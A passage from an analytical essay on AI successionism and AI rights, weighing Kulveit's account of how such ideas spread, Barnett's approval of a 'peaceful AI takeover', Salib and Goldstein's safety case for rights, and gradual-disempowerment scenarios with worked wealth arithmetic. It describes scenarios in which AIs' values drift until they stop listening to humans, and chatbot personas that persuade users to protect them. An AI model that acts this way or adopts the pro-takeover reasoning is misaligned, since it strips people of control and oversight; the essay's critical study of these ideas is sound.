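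Kulveit and Brakel both come close to the remaining charge, that gentle language makes replacement acceptable. Kulveit gives the more developed account.

### How Kulveit thinks successionism spreads

Kulveit asks why successionist ideas catch on, leaving aside whether they are true. He treats ideas much as biologists treat genes. People combine and alter the ideas they come across, and a few of the new versions spread while most go nowhere. Some spread because they are accurate or useful, and others because they include a call to pass them on. He is mainly interested in ideas that spread because they relieve a tension in people's minds.

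Kulveit takes his psychology from predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Errors can also arise when two of a person's beliefs lead to contradictory predictions. He uses this to explain cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. A story that reconciles the beliefs brings relief even if it is false.

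AI causes several kinds of discomfort that people want to relieve. Most people who build advanced AI know the basic argument that humans are unlikely to stay in control of far more powerful minds, yet they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good people. The prospect of becoming obsolete is sad even if nobody dies, and the prospect of human extinction is dreadful. People also like to be on the winning side of history, and warnings about AI clash with what centuries of progress have taught them, that new technology makes life better. Kulveit thinks the discomfort grows as AGI gets nearer and is worst for people who know AI developers.

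Kulveit expects people under this pressure to favour beliefs with three features: AI builders are heroes, they are on the right side of history, and the future will be good. Successionism has all three. He accepts that people more often adopt beliefs with only some of these features, for instance that responsible people should build AI before irresponsible ones do, or that the risk is not very high.

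An earlier account, Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023), gives some independent evidence of the builders' predicament. It describes "doomer accelerationism", the outlook of people who fear AI and press ahead with it. On good days they think this will help people learn to control AI, but on bad days they admit it won't and hope for the best because they can't think of anything else to do. These people feel the conflict that Kulveit describes and have not resolved it by deciding that replacement would be good, so the discomfort can be real without leading to successionism.

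Kulveit also traces these ideas to contempt for humanity, which makes its end seem less tragic, and quotes a tweet by Faggella about the prospect of "dumb apes forever". Another source is Moravec's comparison of AIs to children, which makes it seem natural that they should inherit the world. A third is movements against racism, which taught people to care about those they had excluded. A successionist can borrow the language of these movements to make loyalty to humans sound like bigotry. Kulveit thinks this works well on Western audiences because many of them grew up with civil-rights activists as heroes.

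Chatbots can now spread ideas too. Kulveit sees two opposing pressures on the personas they adopt in conversation. Without moderation, personas last longer if they persuade users to protect them, which favors those that claim consciousness or form emotional bonds. But AI companies want their products to seem harmless, and often instruct them to deny being conscious. He thinks chatbots therefore tend to spread successionist ideas in "softer forms", talking about partnership, cosmic evolution or the moral standing of AIs without mentioning replacement. He expects this to help successionist ideas about AI consciousness and rights, but calls the overall effect unclear.

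Kulveit's claim is narrower than the charge that rights talk disguises replacement. He attributes the softer forms to pressures on chatbots, and he does not say that lawyers or philosophers chose the word "rights" as a euphemism.

### Defending a modest claim and using a bold one

Kulveit accuses successionists of a bad form of argument called a motte-and-bailey. Someone using it makes a bold claim (the bailey), retreats to a modest one (the motte) when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the challenger has gone.

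In Kulveit's example, the modest claim is that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be desirable. The bold claim is that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Someone might accept the modest claim because a far wiser humanity could decide, after long reflection, to hand over to AIs. That possibility is no reason to welcome whatever AIs today's companies build, but a person who has agreed that succession could be good may worry less about the forms that are likely.

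A coexistence proponent could make the same mistake by arguing that we should build superintelligent AIs soon because humans and AIs could live justly under one law. Salib and Goldstein don't argue this, because they ask only what the law should be once dangerous AIs exist. Barnett is more exposed to the accusation because he wants both AI autonomy and faster automation, but he has other reasons for speed, including medical breakthroughs. To support the accusation, a critic would have to show that he relies on a just arrangement being possible when he should be showing that one is likely.

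Brakel warns that the language of rights might hide a way for companies to offload risk. The United Foundation for AI Rights, a campaign group, has compared bans on AI personhood to laws that denied women the vote. Brakel objects that these comparisons "reframe corporate risk management as civil rights advocacy" and make opponents look regressive when they are being prudent. A company could set up an AI as a legal person, have it take risks that the company wouldn't take itself, and let it fail when something went wrong.

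Brakel thinks the comparison conceals a way for companies to escape liability, which is different from replacing humanity. His complaint also has little force against Assadi's scheme, since companies have little commercial reason to promote a law that lets AIs keep their own wages.

### Does gentle language win people over?

The charge about language is partly a claim about how audiences react, and polls give some indication of that. Rights for AIs are unpopular, which one would not expect if talk of rights made replacement acceptable. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77% of registered US voters thought AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, and only 11% thought advanced AIs should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

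The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely US voters, who also overwhelmingly rejected the blunter version, an AI race focused on human replacement. The institute campaigns on the subject and asked respondents to choose between pairs of opposing statements, so its wording may have contributed to the result. The two polls also asked different people different questions. A better test would describe the same future to two similar groups, as partnership to one and as replacement to the other, and compare how many people in each group accepted it.

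Kulveit could answer that the views of most voters matter less than those of the few thousand people building advanced AI. Samuel's reporting gives him some support. The organisers let her attend the symposium on the condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name, because they knew that most people would find their view repugnant. Some people in the industry are evidently willing to discuss replacement in private but not in public, and softer words would be useful to them.

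Prominent successionists don't seem to hide their views. Sutton and Faggella have made their case in talks and podcasts, despite the word "Secretly" in the title of Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Landymore reports that the writer David A. Price calls this camp the "cheerful apocalyptics".

The coexistence proponents also mention the outcomes they are accused of hiding. Barnett writes that human influence may eventually become very small, and Salib and Goldstein admit that rights would not restrain the most powerful AIs. Writers who wanted to conceal a loss of human control would have left these passages out. This is a good answer to the charge of deliberate disguise, but a weaker one to the claim that gentle language soothes people, since many will hear the word "partnership" without reading the essays.

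### Replies to Kulveit

Many commenters on Kulveit's essay objected to his method. How a belief spreads does not show whether it is false, and Kulveit says at the start that he won't consider whether successionist claims are true. But he also calls successionism "false and dangerous" and gives his counterarguments only in an appendix. One reader thought this was hard to reconcile with a neutral study of ideas. The same reader warned that if we explain beliefs almost entirely by the comfort they bring, and ignore that people may have reasoned their way to them, we will have to distrust nearly all beliefs, including our own.

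Kulveit replied that questions about value and the distant future are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that without philosophical discipline they adopt whatever philosophy suits their existing beliefs. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses, and that competent readers find clear mistakes in the arguments for them. Critics can't say the same about AI rights. Goldstein and Ratoff are both philosophers, and their arguments are detailed enough that critics can point out any errors directly, without guessing at anyone's psychology.

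Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that Kulveit could have written much the same essay about "AI safety". People who warn about AI get to be heroes too, and they may enjoy feeling they know an important secret. One commenter noted that the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested this feeling is part of the appeal. The reader who selected the essay for the forum's curated list wondered whether a very high estimate of the risk might itself be comforting. Further bad news hurts less if you already expect disaster, and it's a relief to think your own failures won't decide the outcome.

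Ngo also thought it bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three essays, first a neutral one on how ideas spread, then a rebuttal of successionism, and then an account of why it spreads. Kulveit said that readers get confused when he explains the theory without a case study, but accepted that he should have used several examples. He added that he had similar concerns about how beliefs in AI doom spread and had made notes for an essay on them. His method therefore gives no reason to trust critics of AI rights more than proponents.

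The explanation based on builders' guilt also fits some proponents poorly. Moravec wrote about machine descendants decades before today's AI companies existed. Salib and Goldstein work at universities. Barnett held similar views before he co-founded Mechanize, although he and Kulveit disagree about how much his views have changed. One commenter on the essay argued that powerful AI is the best way to keep any intelligence alive in the solar system, because without it humans will probably find some way to destroy themselves. He said he didn't work in AI, so the temptations Kulveit describes didn't apply to him.

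These cases are evidence against Kulveit's explanation of how particular people came to their views, but they matter less for his account of which views become popular. Moravec may have been sincere in 1988, and AI developers may still repeat his ideas because they find them comforting. Kulveit also lists other sources of discomfort that affect people outside the industry, such as the fear of obsolescence. Another commenter doubted that most successionists feel any discomfort. On this view, they have always assumed that progress is good, so they never seriously consider the downsides.

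Kulveit offers quotations as evidence but no figures. His account implies that successionism should be more common among people closer to AI development and should grow as AGI approaches, which researchers could check. Samuel reports that it has gained ground among technologists over the past decade and is now spreading beyond Silicon Valley, which is consistent with this. But people who already like the idea of succession may choose to work in AI, and people who work in AI may know more about what it can do. A survey that found more successionists at AI companies than elsewhere would fit all three explanations. To distinguish them, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years and see whose views changed after they took the job.

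## Do the proponents say they want AIs to take over?

Some critics say that coexistence proponents want AIs to take over, and the proponents have written enough to check this. Barnett has written the most. Besides his essays, he has posted hundreds of comments on AI risk since at least 2023, and in some he calls a transfer of power to AIs good. Salib, Goldstein and Assadi have said less about such a transfer, and they defend AI rights mainly as a way to prevent a war.

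### Barnett's two kinds of disempowerment

Barnett distinguishes violent from peaceful disempowerment because he thinks people who discuss AI risk treat every loss of human control as the same disaster. In violent disempowerment, AIs take power by force, which he considers morally bad. In peaceful disempowerment, humans lose most of their relative wealth, prestige and decision-making power, but nobody attacks them and they keep their legal rights. Barnett would not call it peaceful if AIs waited until they were strong and then turned on people, or if they subverted courts and parliaments until humans had no rights left.

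He has described the peaceful kind in two ways that don't quite match. In his essay on AI autonomy, he asks whether the change happens without violence or catastrophe. In a later exchange with Kulveit, he said that humans "willingly transfer power to AIs through legal and economic processes". A slow decline that harmed nobody but nobody agreed to would fit only the first description.

Barnett argues that such a loss need not hurt individuals, using his comparison with the aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution. He takes it from *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, which uses it to warn people who expect to live off AI labour. Barnett instead emphasises that many aristocrats grew richer by investing in industry. Even those who didn't often did well, despite occasional violence, because most of the new wealth came from growth rather than being taken from them.

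The comparison to aristocrats supports the limited point that a group can lose its dominance while many of its members live well. But few people today wish that aristocrats still ruled, so a reader who accepts the comparison has also partly accepted that human dominance is a privilege nobody should miss. Barnett's critics would dispute that.

Barnett has approved of a peaceful AI takeover since at least 2023, when he wrote that the phrase "AI takeover" also covers benign cases in which AIs get legal rights and people hire them to run society. "A peaceful AI takeover would be good, IMO," he added. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he was "pretty happy" to bring unaligned AIs into the legal system and grant them "some control of the future", as he would with human children who don't share his exact values. In 2025 he was slightly more guarded, saying that a peaceful transfer "will likely be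 morally good, or at least morally neutral".

These remarks describe different outcomes. Giving AIs some control, as we give some to children, sounds like shared power, the first step on the five-step scale. Having AIs run society is closer to step 3, comfort without control, since people can dismiss a hired government only if it agrees to leave.

Barnett also argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that rights would give AIs less reason to deceive people and would let both sides gain from trade. This practical argument is close to Salib and Goldstein's, and someone could accept it without having an opinion on who should rule.

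### The dispute with Kulveit

Kulveit's dispute with Barnett began over an article in which the three founders of Mechanize argued that nobody can prevent the full automation of the economy. Kulveit called it an example of what happens when "smart people do evil things" and their minds find reasons to see themselves as heroes. He thought the founders ignored the possibility that humanity could learn to act together. He said they promised medical cures but did not explain what people would do in a fully automated economy or what they themselves believed about morality.

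As he understood it, at least one of them did not believe in consciousness or first-person experience, yet held that future AIs would matter morally simply because they had goals. He thought this philosophy led them to welcome whatever AIs replaced humanity, and to regard the end of humans as "not a big deal".

Kulveit did not say which founder he meant, but the discussion soon turned to Barnett, whose published views only partly fit the description. Barnett leans towards preference utilitarianism, the theory that morality is about satisfying the preferences of all beings that have them. He thinks an AI could have moral worth even if it did not feel pleasure and pain as we do. But the AIs he has in mind have rich psychologies and coherent preferences, which is more than having a goal. He also argues that advanced AIs may well have subjective experiences, which is hard to reconcile with the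 claim that he doesn't believe in such experiences.

Kulveit's better evidence was a 2023 comment in which Barnett described how he thought AI would most likely go wrong. In this scenario, AIs and robots gradually take over work until they produce nearly everything. Humans retire and hand over "all the keys of power", keeping only their titles. At first, almost all the AIs are content to work for people, but their values drift, and eventually they decide to follow different rules. Humans end up disempowered or extinct. Barnett called this somewhat likely and "very bad", and wasn't sure what to do about it, though he hoped AIs could help people see it coming. Kulveit compared the comment with the 2025 article, which he thought presented much the same future as inevitable and good. He concluded that Barnett had forgotten his own reasons for thinking it avoidable.

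Barnett replied that his views had changed, but by less than Kulveit inferred. He quoted his other 2023 comment, about a peaceful takeover being good, and said he had chosen his words poorly in the doom story and should have distinguished two kinds of disempowerment. He said he had always objected mainly to AIs seizing power suddenly, by unlawful or violent means and against the wishes of human society, and had far fewer objections to their gaining it gradually through legal rights and trade. This second scenario, he wrote, "is what I hope I am working to enable".

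The other comment supports his explanation, since it shows he already thought well of a peaceful takeover in 2023. But in the doom story, humans willingly hand over power before anything goes wrong. The AIs can later stop listening without consequences only because people have already given up the means to resist. Barnett says this story is still his best guess about how AI could go wrong. So by his own account, the outcome he hopes to enable is also the first stage of the failure he thinks most likely.

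Another participant asked about harm that breaks no law, such as AIs buying up farmland for other uses until many people could no longer provide for themselves. Barnett said it would be bad if AIs' actions left a large fraction of humans destitute and dying, and equally bad if humans caused it. He thought this unlikely because he expects automation to create enough wealth for everyone. So his approval of a peaceful transfer depends both on AIs obeying the law and on people living well afterwards.

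Some commenters tried to infer what the founders wanted from how much of their article they gave to each argument. One pointed out that they spent nearly all of it arguing that superintelligence was inevitable and only a closing paragraph arguing that it was good. To this commenter, they seemed to think they were doing something bad and needed an excuse. Another said that relative length was only trivial evidence, and a third said that the closing paragraph was there to lead into a job advertisement. Barnett's direct statements are better evidence than these guesses.

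### Three claims about extinction

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to find the best ways to do good, thought that Barnett's posts moved between three ideas:

- It might be fine if AI development literally led to human extinction, because the result might be better overall.
- We should care as much about humans harming sentient, human-like AIs as about AIs harming humans.
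- AI's benefits to people alive today outweigh its risks, and any moral view that would have us pause over a tiny risk of extinction also implies, if taken seriously, that extinction might be fine.

The commenter found the ideas about harming AIs and about present benefits reasonable, but worried that they concealed the idea that extinction might be fine. That idea seemed "super-crazy and evil" to the commenter, like a Nazi-style view that genocide is acceptable if the replacements are better. If Barnett meant only that AI would help people alive today, he would not need to mention the moral standing of AIs. Yet he sometimes seemed to offer that standing as a reason to press on even though AI might kill everyone, which makes sense mainly if AIs could make up for the loss of humans. Even so, the commenter doubted that Barnett meant to endorse extinction.

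Barnett answered that it would be "a devastating tragedy if every human being died", and that he didn't want an AI to replace him or anyone else by force. He disagreed with other people about how large the tragedy would be. Since he thinks an AI civilisation could carry on much of what is valuable, he called extinction "still incredibly awful, but not on a cosmic scale". The commenter thanked him and said this helped.

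How much would be lost in an extinction affects how much risk is worth running. Barnett estimates that a ten-year delay to medical advances could contribute to about a billion early deaths. If the only loss from extinction were eight billion lives, a pause that caused such a delay would save lives overall only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 12.5 percentage points. If extinction would also prevent a hundred trillion future lives, and nothing could make up for them, a cut of about 0.001 percentage points would be enough. These sums are crude because they treat all deaths as equal, but they show why Barnett's opinion of AI civilisation affects his opinion of a pause. He accepts that speeding up AI could be the better choice even if it slightly raised the risk of human extinction.

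According to his reply, Barnett does not think extinction would be fine, but the commenter's suspicion was partly right. Barnett considers human extinction less bad because of the value he expects AIs to create, so he is willing to accept more risk of it.

Barnett also criticized supporters of a pause in return. Many have told him that a pause could be worthwhile even if billions of people died sooner for lack of medical progress, and he thinks they undervalue people who are alive now. He admits that they would not describe themselves that way. They do not want those deaths, just as he does not want extinction.

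### "Happy to take that trade"

The essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, also by Barnett, gives critics more to quote. In it, he predicts that humans and AIs will coexist peacefully, welcomes efforts to make that more likely, and says it would be a terrible tragedy if AIs turned violent. But he also compares humanity to a tribe of hunter-gatherers at the dawn of farming. He says the tribe was right, in an important sense, to see farming as a threat to everything that mattered, since war, slavery and population replacement wiped out entire hunter-gatherer cultures, but that the world was larger than those cultures and went on without them.

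Barnett likewise thinks the world is larger than humanity. He expects most future friendships, discoveries and acts of kindness to happen among digital people, to whom the word "human" may no longer clearly apply. People alive today face the loss of the world they know in return for prosperity. He is "happy to take that trade", and glad his ancestors were too. The future he describes lies between step 2, in which humans are a comfortable minority, and step 4, in which their descendants have become something else.

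In comments on the essay, Barnett distinguished the loss of our way of life from the extinction of our species. He thought extinction would be "very bad" and the risk of it small but credible. He also suspected that the arrival of AI would be more peaceful than that of farming. But he is glad his ancestors took up farming, even though some peoples replaced others in the process. He calls that violence "undeniably horrible" and still thinks the change was good overall. By the same reasoning, someone could look back on a violent transition to AI as horrible but good overall.

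An earlier draft called the boundary around the human species arbitrary. The revised essay says that leaving non-human life out of our moral thinking may one day feel arbitrary. The new wording is more cautious and no longer suggests that the human species isn't special now.

Barnett has a financial interest in faster automation. His company, Mechanize, builds simulated workplaces in which AIs learn to do people's jobs, and sells them to AI companies. He concedes that outsiders could plausibly suspect that money has shaped his views, and that he stands to profit from them far more than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, does from his. But he says that he formed his core views before he was in a position to profit much from them, and that he had no plan to found an AI company until very shortly before he did. He adds that if he were looking for excuses, he could have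 kept quiet. His comments from 2023 support his account of the order of events, but they can't show whether the company has since made him more confident.

The founders also think extinction is unlikely. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which predicts that superintelligent AIs will pursue alien goals and kill everyone as a side effect. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which gave humans tastes that nobody could have predicted. The founders answer that evolution can shape a brain only through its genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so the results should be much closer to what developers intend. They also expect a long period in which AIs, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. During that time, developers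 could notice and correct problems.

This second argument works only if the problems appear while people can still fix them. Right or wrong, the founders are arguing that extinction won't happen, which they would have less reason to do if they didn't mind it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *You Better Mechanize*, thinks both their forecasts and their values explain why they started the company. They expected AGI to be relatively far off and its problems to be easy, and they didn't mind some outcomes that he minds very much. Given what Barnett has written about a peaceful takeover, his explanation seems fair.

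### Rights for the sake of safety

Salib and Goldstein say that human safety, "rather than AI welfare", is the right framework for thinking about AI rights. They write in their abstract that humans and AIs each have reason to "permanently disempower or destroy the other", and they want to remove that danger. They therefore count a lasting loss of human power as a disaster, at least when an attack causes it. On the AXRP podcast, Salib said that present law, which treats AIs as property, probably makes an existential catastrophe more likely.

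Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues on economic grounds that property and contract rights for AGIs would lay the groundwork for growth on the scale of a new Industrial Revolution. The people of 2100 might then see us as poor and short-lived, much as people in 1975 saw those of 1800. The argument assumes that humans will still exist in 2100 and that they should be the ones to benefit.

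Neither argument depends on whether it would be acceptable for AIs to dominate in the long run. A reader of a forum post by Salib and Goldstein came close to raising this by asking whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. One of the two replied that it depended on whether humans kept an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods, and also pointed to cost disease, the tendency of spending to shift towards work that machines have not made more productive. If AIs made most things cheaply, people might spend a growing share of their money on whatever humans still did. The reply is about what people could earn, and does not address whether a world that AIs mostly owned would be acceptable if people earned enough to live well in it.

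Salib and Goldstein propose safeguards such as denying AIs the right to improve themselves or reproduce freely. This is some evidence that they do not want AIs to take over, since someone who did would have little reason to propose these limits. The safeguards do not rule out humans slowly losing dominance through trade, however, and an argument based on safety does not by itself give a reason to oppose that loss, provided that people stay safe.

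Assadi also begins with safety, offering property rights as protection against a violent revolt, but he is fond of the AIs too. He thinks most leading models have values much closer to his own than the average human's are, and he cannot name a politician whose moral reasoning seems to him as good as that of Anthropic's model Claude.

In his interview on AXRP, Assadi predicted that AIs would control most property, "kind of regardless of what we do", unless people somehow never build them. He expected them to work better than humans, earn higher wages and invest the money. In that world, he said, humans would have no reason to fight a war with them. If people fought anyway, or denied AIs all rights, they might end up like the Cherokee, with less than they were due but still with something. Assadi was forecasting lost dominance (step 2), though he expressed no regret about it.

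Assadi was warmer about transformation (step 4). The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his book *Deep Utopia* that people altered enough to do useful work in the far future would no longer be recognisably human. Assadi was unconvinced, and thought that continual upgrades sounded "a bit more fun than retiring". He does care somewhat about what survives, though, and said that a person might reasonably accept some extra risk of a big war with AIs in return for their own values lasting longer.

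### Wanting, accepting and risking

A woman has an aching tooth pulled because she wants the pain to stop. She accepts that her jaw will almost certainly be sore for a few days, and she runs a small risk of infection. One way to tell whether she wants an outcome or merely accepts it is to imagine that it doesn't happen. If her jaw weren't sore, she would be pleased, and nobody would say her plan had failed. Philosophers draw this distinction between intended and foreseen harm, and many think it is worse to intend a harm than merely to foresee it.

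Salib and Goldstein do not want AIs to take over. Their plan would succeed completely if humans stayed safe and kept most of the world's power. An AI might use its rights to become too strong to resist, but they propose limits to reduce that risk. It is less clear whether they would accept humans gradually losing dominance without being harmed.

Assadi expects AIs to own most things and accepts this. He does not consider it an effect of his proposal, because he expects it to happen with or without AI rights. His argument for rights would be just as strong if humans somehow kept most of the property. He also risks human extinction. He thinks rights would make it less likely, but his employer is helping to build the AIs that create the risk.

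It is harder to tell whether Barnett wants AIs to take over or only accepts it as a side effect. He says he wants to speed up AI because it could save billions of lives and raise living standards, and he could get those benefits even if humans kept most of the power. He would still object if people kept their power by holding AIs in something like slavery. These views fit someone who accepts human decline as a side effect. But he has also said that a peaceful takeover would be good and that he hopes he is working to enable one, which suggests that he wants it to happen.

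Critics are right that Barnett welcomes the loss of human dominance, and even of human control, as long as it happens peacefully and people live well afterwards. He thinks it more realistic to suppose that preventing an AI takeover today would only delay the loss of human control. He has also written that ensuring "a positive transition to artificial life" is a more useful goal than preventing the extinction of all intelligent life, AIs included, which he thinks has about a 1% chance of happening this century. Someone who expects a transition anyway may simply hope that it is peaceful, but Barnett's statement that a peaceful takeover "would be good" does not depend on its being inevitable.

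It would be wrong to say that Barnett wants humans to die out. He treats extinction as a risk, and calls speeding up AI acceptable only if developers also take adequate safety measures. But the distinction between intended and foreseen harm does not help him much. When someone asked who had given AI companies the right to risk eight billion lives, he answered that he was not a deontologist, meaning someone who thinks that some acts are wrong whatever their results. He judges acts by their consequences, and is not persuaded that causing harm is worse than allowing it. People who reason like this usually see little moral difference between intending a harm and knowingly bringing it about. So his defence has to rest on his estimate that the risk is small and that the lives AI could save justify it.

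Most of that risk comes from building powerful AIs quickly, and Barnett believes that giving them rights would reduce it. Someone could accept his legal proposal and still think he wants to build them far too quickly.

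## Would legal equality end in replacement even if no law were broken?

Legal equality could have effects its proponents do not want. Suppose AIs get property rights, pay their taxes, keep their contracts and never use weapons. Humans might still lose almost all their influence, because AIs would do nearly every job better and own more each year.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, the computer scientist David Duvenaud and four colleagues described how this could happen in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human workers, taxpayers and audiences. A government that starved its population, for example, would soon have no revenue.

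AI weakens both kinds of influence. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AIs outcompetes one that doesn't, so most people lose their wages and the bargaining power that came with them. AIs produce more and more of the culture, including companionship, and some of it may exploit human weaknesses. Officials hand decisions to AIs, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens.

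Each loss makes the others worse. Companies that profit from automation can use some of their profits to influence politicians and public opinion, which makes further automation easier. People who hold back from automating lose out to competitors who don't. Kulveit and his colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence and might eventually lack the resources to stay alive.

Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that none of this requires AIs to be misaligned, disobey orders or conspire. Duvenaud told Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that it could happen even if AIs faithfully followed their operators' goals. In his personal judgement, the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, was 70–80%.

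Replacement could begin before AIs act alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of humans and AIs. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work will gradually reflect less of what people care about, even while humans still appear to be doing it.

Critics of the paper disagree about which kind of dependence protects people. Mowshowitz doubts that taxes matter much and thinks rulers restrain themselves because people can strike, rebel or not turn up to work. A commenter on Kulveit's dispute with Barnett went further, arguing that the powerful treated ordinary people badly for most of history even though they always needed their labour. In the commenter's view, treatment improved when firearms made mass armies worthwhile and will worsen when AI weapons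 make such armies useless. Kulveit replied that rulers can use one kind of power to gain another, for example by hiring mercenaries with oil money, and that modern armies could already crush most unrest. If the commenter is right, who commands the robot weapons matters more than whether AIs may own shares.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and his colleagues include only feedback that makes the decline worse. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which is not how societies usually behave. People act on what they expect to happen. If enough depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of losing control to AIs could likewise produce mass movements, new laws or violent conflict long before AIs dominate anything.

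Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a steady decline, but none to think that resistance would succeed. Kulveit doesn't consider the decline inevitable either, and his paper is more plausible as an account of what happens if people fail to act together. A backlash would also be a problem for Salib and Goldstein, because the peace they propose depends on AIs expecting their rights to last.

### Retirement, and then drift

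Barnett's 2023 doom story also begins without any crime. AIs and robots go from producing 10% of the economy to nearly all of it in one to ten years, and growth speeds up at least tenfold. Humans retire on empty titles, while environmental pressures and cultural evolution, among other causes, make the AIs' values drift until the AIs stop listening to humans. Barnett thought all this could happen within years or decades, even if alignment had been nearly perfect and no AI had deceived anyone.

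He put the chance of this outcome at no more than 50%, mainly because AIs might warn people in time and suggest remedies. But there might be no remedy, or it might take a superintelligence to find one, by which time it would be too late. People might also ignore the advice, or be unable to coordinate well enough to follow it.

One reader asked why the AIs would let this happen, since AIs that start out caring about what humans want should worry about drift as much as humans do. An AI that tries to do what people would want after careful thought would also want to correct its own small mistakes about what that is. The reader accepted that competition might push everyone to skimp on such checks.

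Barnett answered that humans don't prevent drift in their own values. Preventing it would mean controlling what adults say and hear, and few people think that is worth the trouble. Each change seems harmless when it happens, and many people consider it moral progress. He was somewhat more hopeful about AI because he guessed that people would take extreme measures to keep AIs' values fixed, including some that would violate rights if used on humans.

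This is a serious problem for Barnett's later proposal, because giving AIs the autonomy of human adults would presumably outlaw some of the measures he hoped in 2023 would prevent drift. A proponent could reply that AIs with rights might accept regular inspections in return for some benefit, as pilots accept medical examinations. Salib and Goldstein's scheme, which denies AIs privacy and unsupervised self-improvement, would accommodate such inspections more easily than Barnett's.

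### Richer, with a smaller share

People could lose most of their economic influence even if AIs' values never changed. In an invented example, not a forecast, humans start with wealth of 100 and AIs with 1. Human wealth grows by 2% a year and AI wealth by 30%, and nobody steals anything.

| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 122 | 14 | 90% |
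| 20 | 149 | 190 | 44% |
| 30 | 181 | 2,620 | 6.5% |

After ten years, AIs would still look like a minor part of the economy. They would own as much as humans in year 19 and more than 14 times as much by year 30, when humans would be 81% richer than at the start.

Barnett compares such changes to immigration. In the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he argues that newcomers reduce natives' share of wealth and political influence, but trade with them can make everyone better off. In the example, people would be better off if they wanted things AIs could make in growing quantities, such as cars or medicines. But nobody can make much more land. If land prices rose in line with total wealth, they would be almost 28 times as high after 30 years, and human wealth would buy only about 6.5% of the land it once did.

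This result comes from the difference between the two growth rates. A commenter asked Barnett whether AIs would eventually own all the capital if they earned better returns than humans. They would, but it could take a long time. Suppose people owned shares in the same companies as AIs but spent a little more of the income than AIs did, so that people's wealth grew by 25% a year. People would still hold about 97% of all wealth after 30 years, and AIs would need about 117 years to match them. A future like the one Assadi described on AXRP, in which humans live on their investments, therefore depends on most people owning investments early and on those investments keeping up.

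There are reasons to expect AIs' wealth to keep growing faster than people's. People spend much of their income on living expenses, and superintelligent AIs would probably invest better. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that food can give a person only so much brainpower, whereas an AI with more computing power can run more copies of itself, reason for longer and remember more. An AI therefore has a reason to reinvest nearly everything it earns.

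Governments could close the gap with taxes. To keep the shares equal from year 19 on, they would have to transfer 14% of AI wealth to humans every year. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests a progressive tax on AI-generated revenue. Mowshowitz supports trying it, but he expects nearly all income to come from AIs in one way or another, and he expects that people could disguise AI income as their own.

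### Could AIs lawfully buy the farmland?

An AI that wants land for solar panels or data centres might offer a farmer more than the land can earn from wheat, and the farmer will usually sell. The sale is lawful and benefits both parties. But if enough farmers sell, food prices rise, and people who had no say in the sales can no longer afford to eat.

Data centres have not caused this so far. The writer Andy Masley, quoted in Willison (2026), notes that American farmers sold an area the size of Colorado between 2000 and 2024. That is 77 times as much land as data centres will occupy in 2028, yet farmers grew more food than ever. But if data-centre land grew by 30% a year, like the AIs' wealth in the example, it would reach Colorado's area in about 17 years and exceed all US farmland roughly a decade later. Builders would probably turn to deserts and more efficient chips long before that. Still,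 the small area data centres use today is weak evidence about how much land they would use in an economy that doubles every few years.

Barnett thinks abundance would make it easy to provide for everyone, and expected people to live on interest, dividends, asset sales, help from relatives, charity, welfare and jobs where customers prefer a human, such as childcare.

Some of these sources would do little for people who are short of land. Interest, dividends and sales of assets come from wealth that people already own, which in the example falls far behind land prices. Help from relatives only moves money between humans, and so does childcare if all the customers are human. Welfare and charity are more promising because they could draw on AI wealth. In year 30, a 1% tax on that wealth would raise about 26, a seventh of everything humans own. So Barnett is right that supporting everyone would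 be cheap. But voters would need the power to pass the tax and make AIs pay it, and *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will lose this kind of influence.

Pensioners are evidence for Barnett's side, since they vote and receive an income without working. But the workers who pay for them expect to grow old too, and many of those workers are the pensioners' children. The commenter who raised the farmland worry also objected to a society in which more than 90% of people need welfare or charity to survive, because they would have no bargaining power if the payments stopped.

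The danger would be much greater for people who owned no land. They would face higher prices, while people who kept their farms and houses would get richer much faster than the 2% a year in the example as their land rose in value.

Legislators could also reserve some farmland for humans. *Trading Acres* (2026), a law review article on financial investors in farmland, discusses limits on ownership as an existing remedy and lists evasion and disputed definitions among the obstacles. AIs might evade a limit by paying people to buy land for them, which is why Mowshowitz doubts that governments could enforce restrictions on AI ownership. Reserving land for humans would depart from strict legal equality, though no more than laws that restrict foreign buyers do.

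### When a bargain becomes extortion

Barnett's confidence in trade draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational opponents go to war only when bargaining fails, because some peaceful deal would leave both better off than war would. Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher, replied that such a deal could still be terrible for the weaker party.

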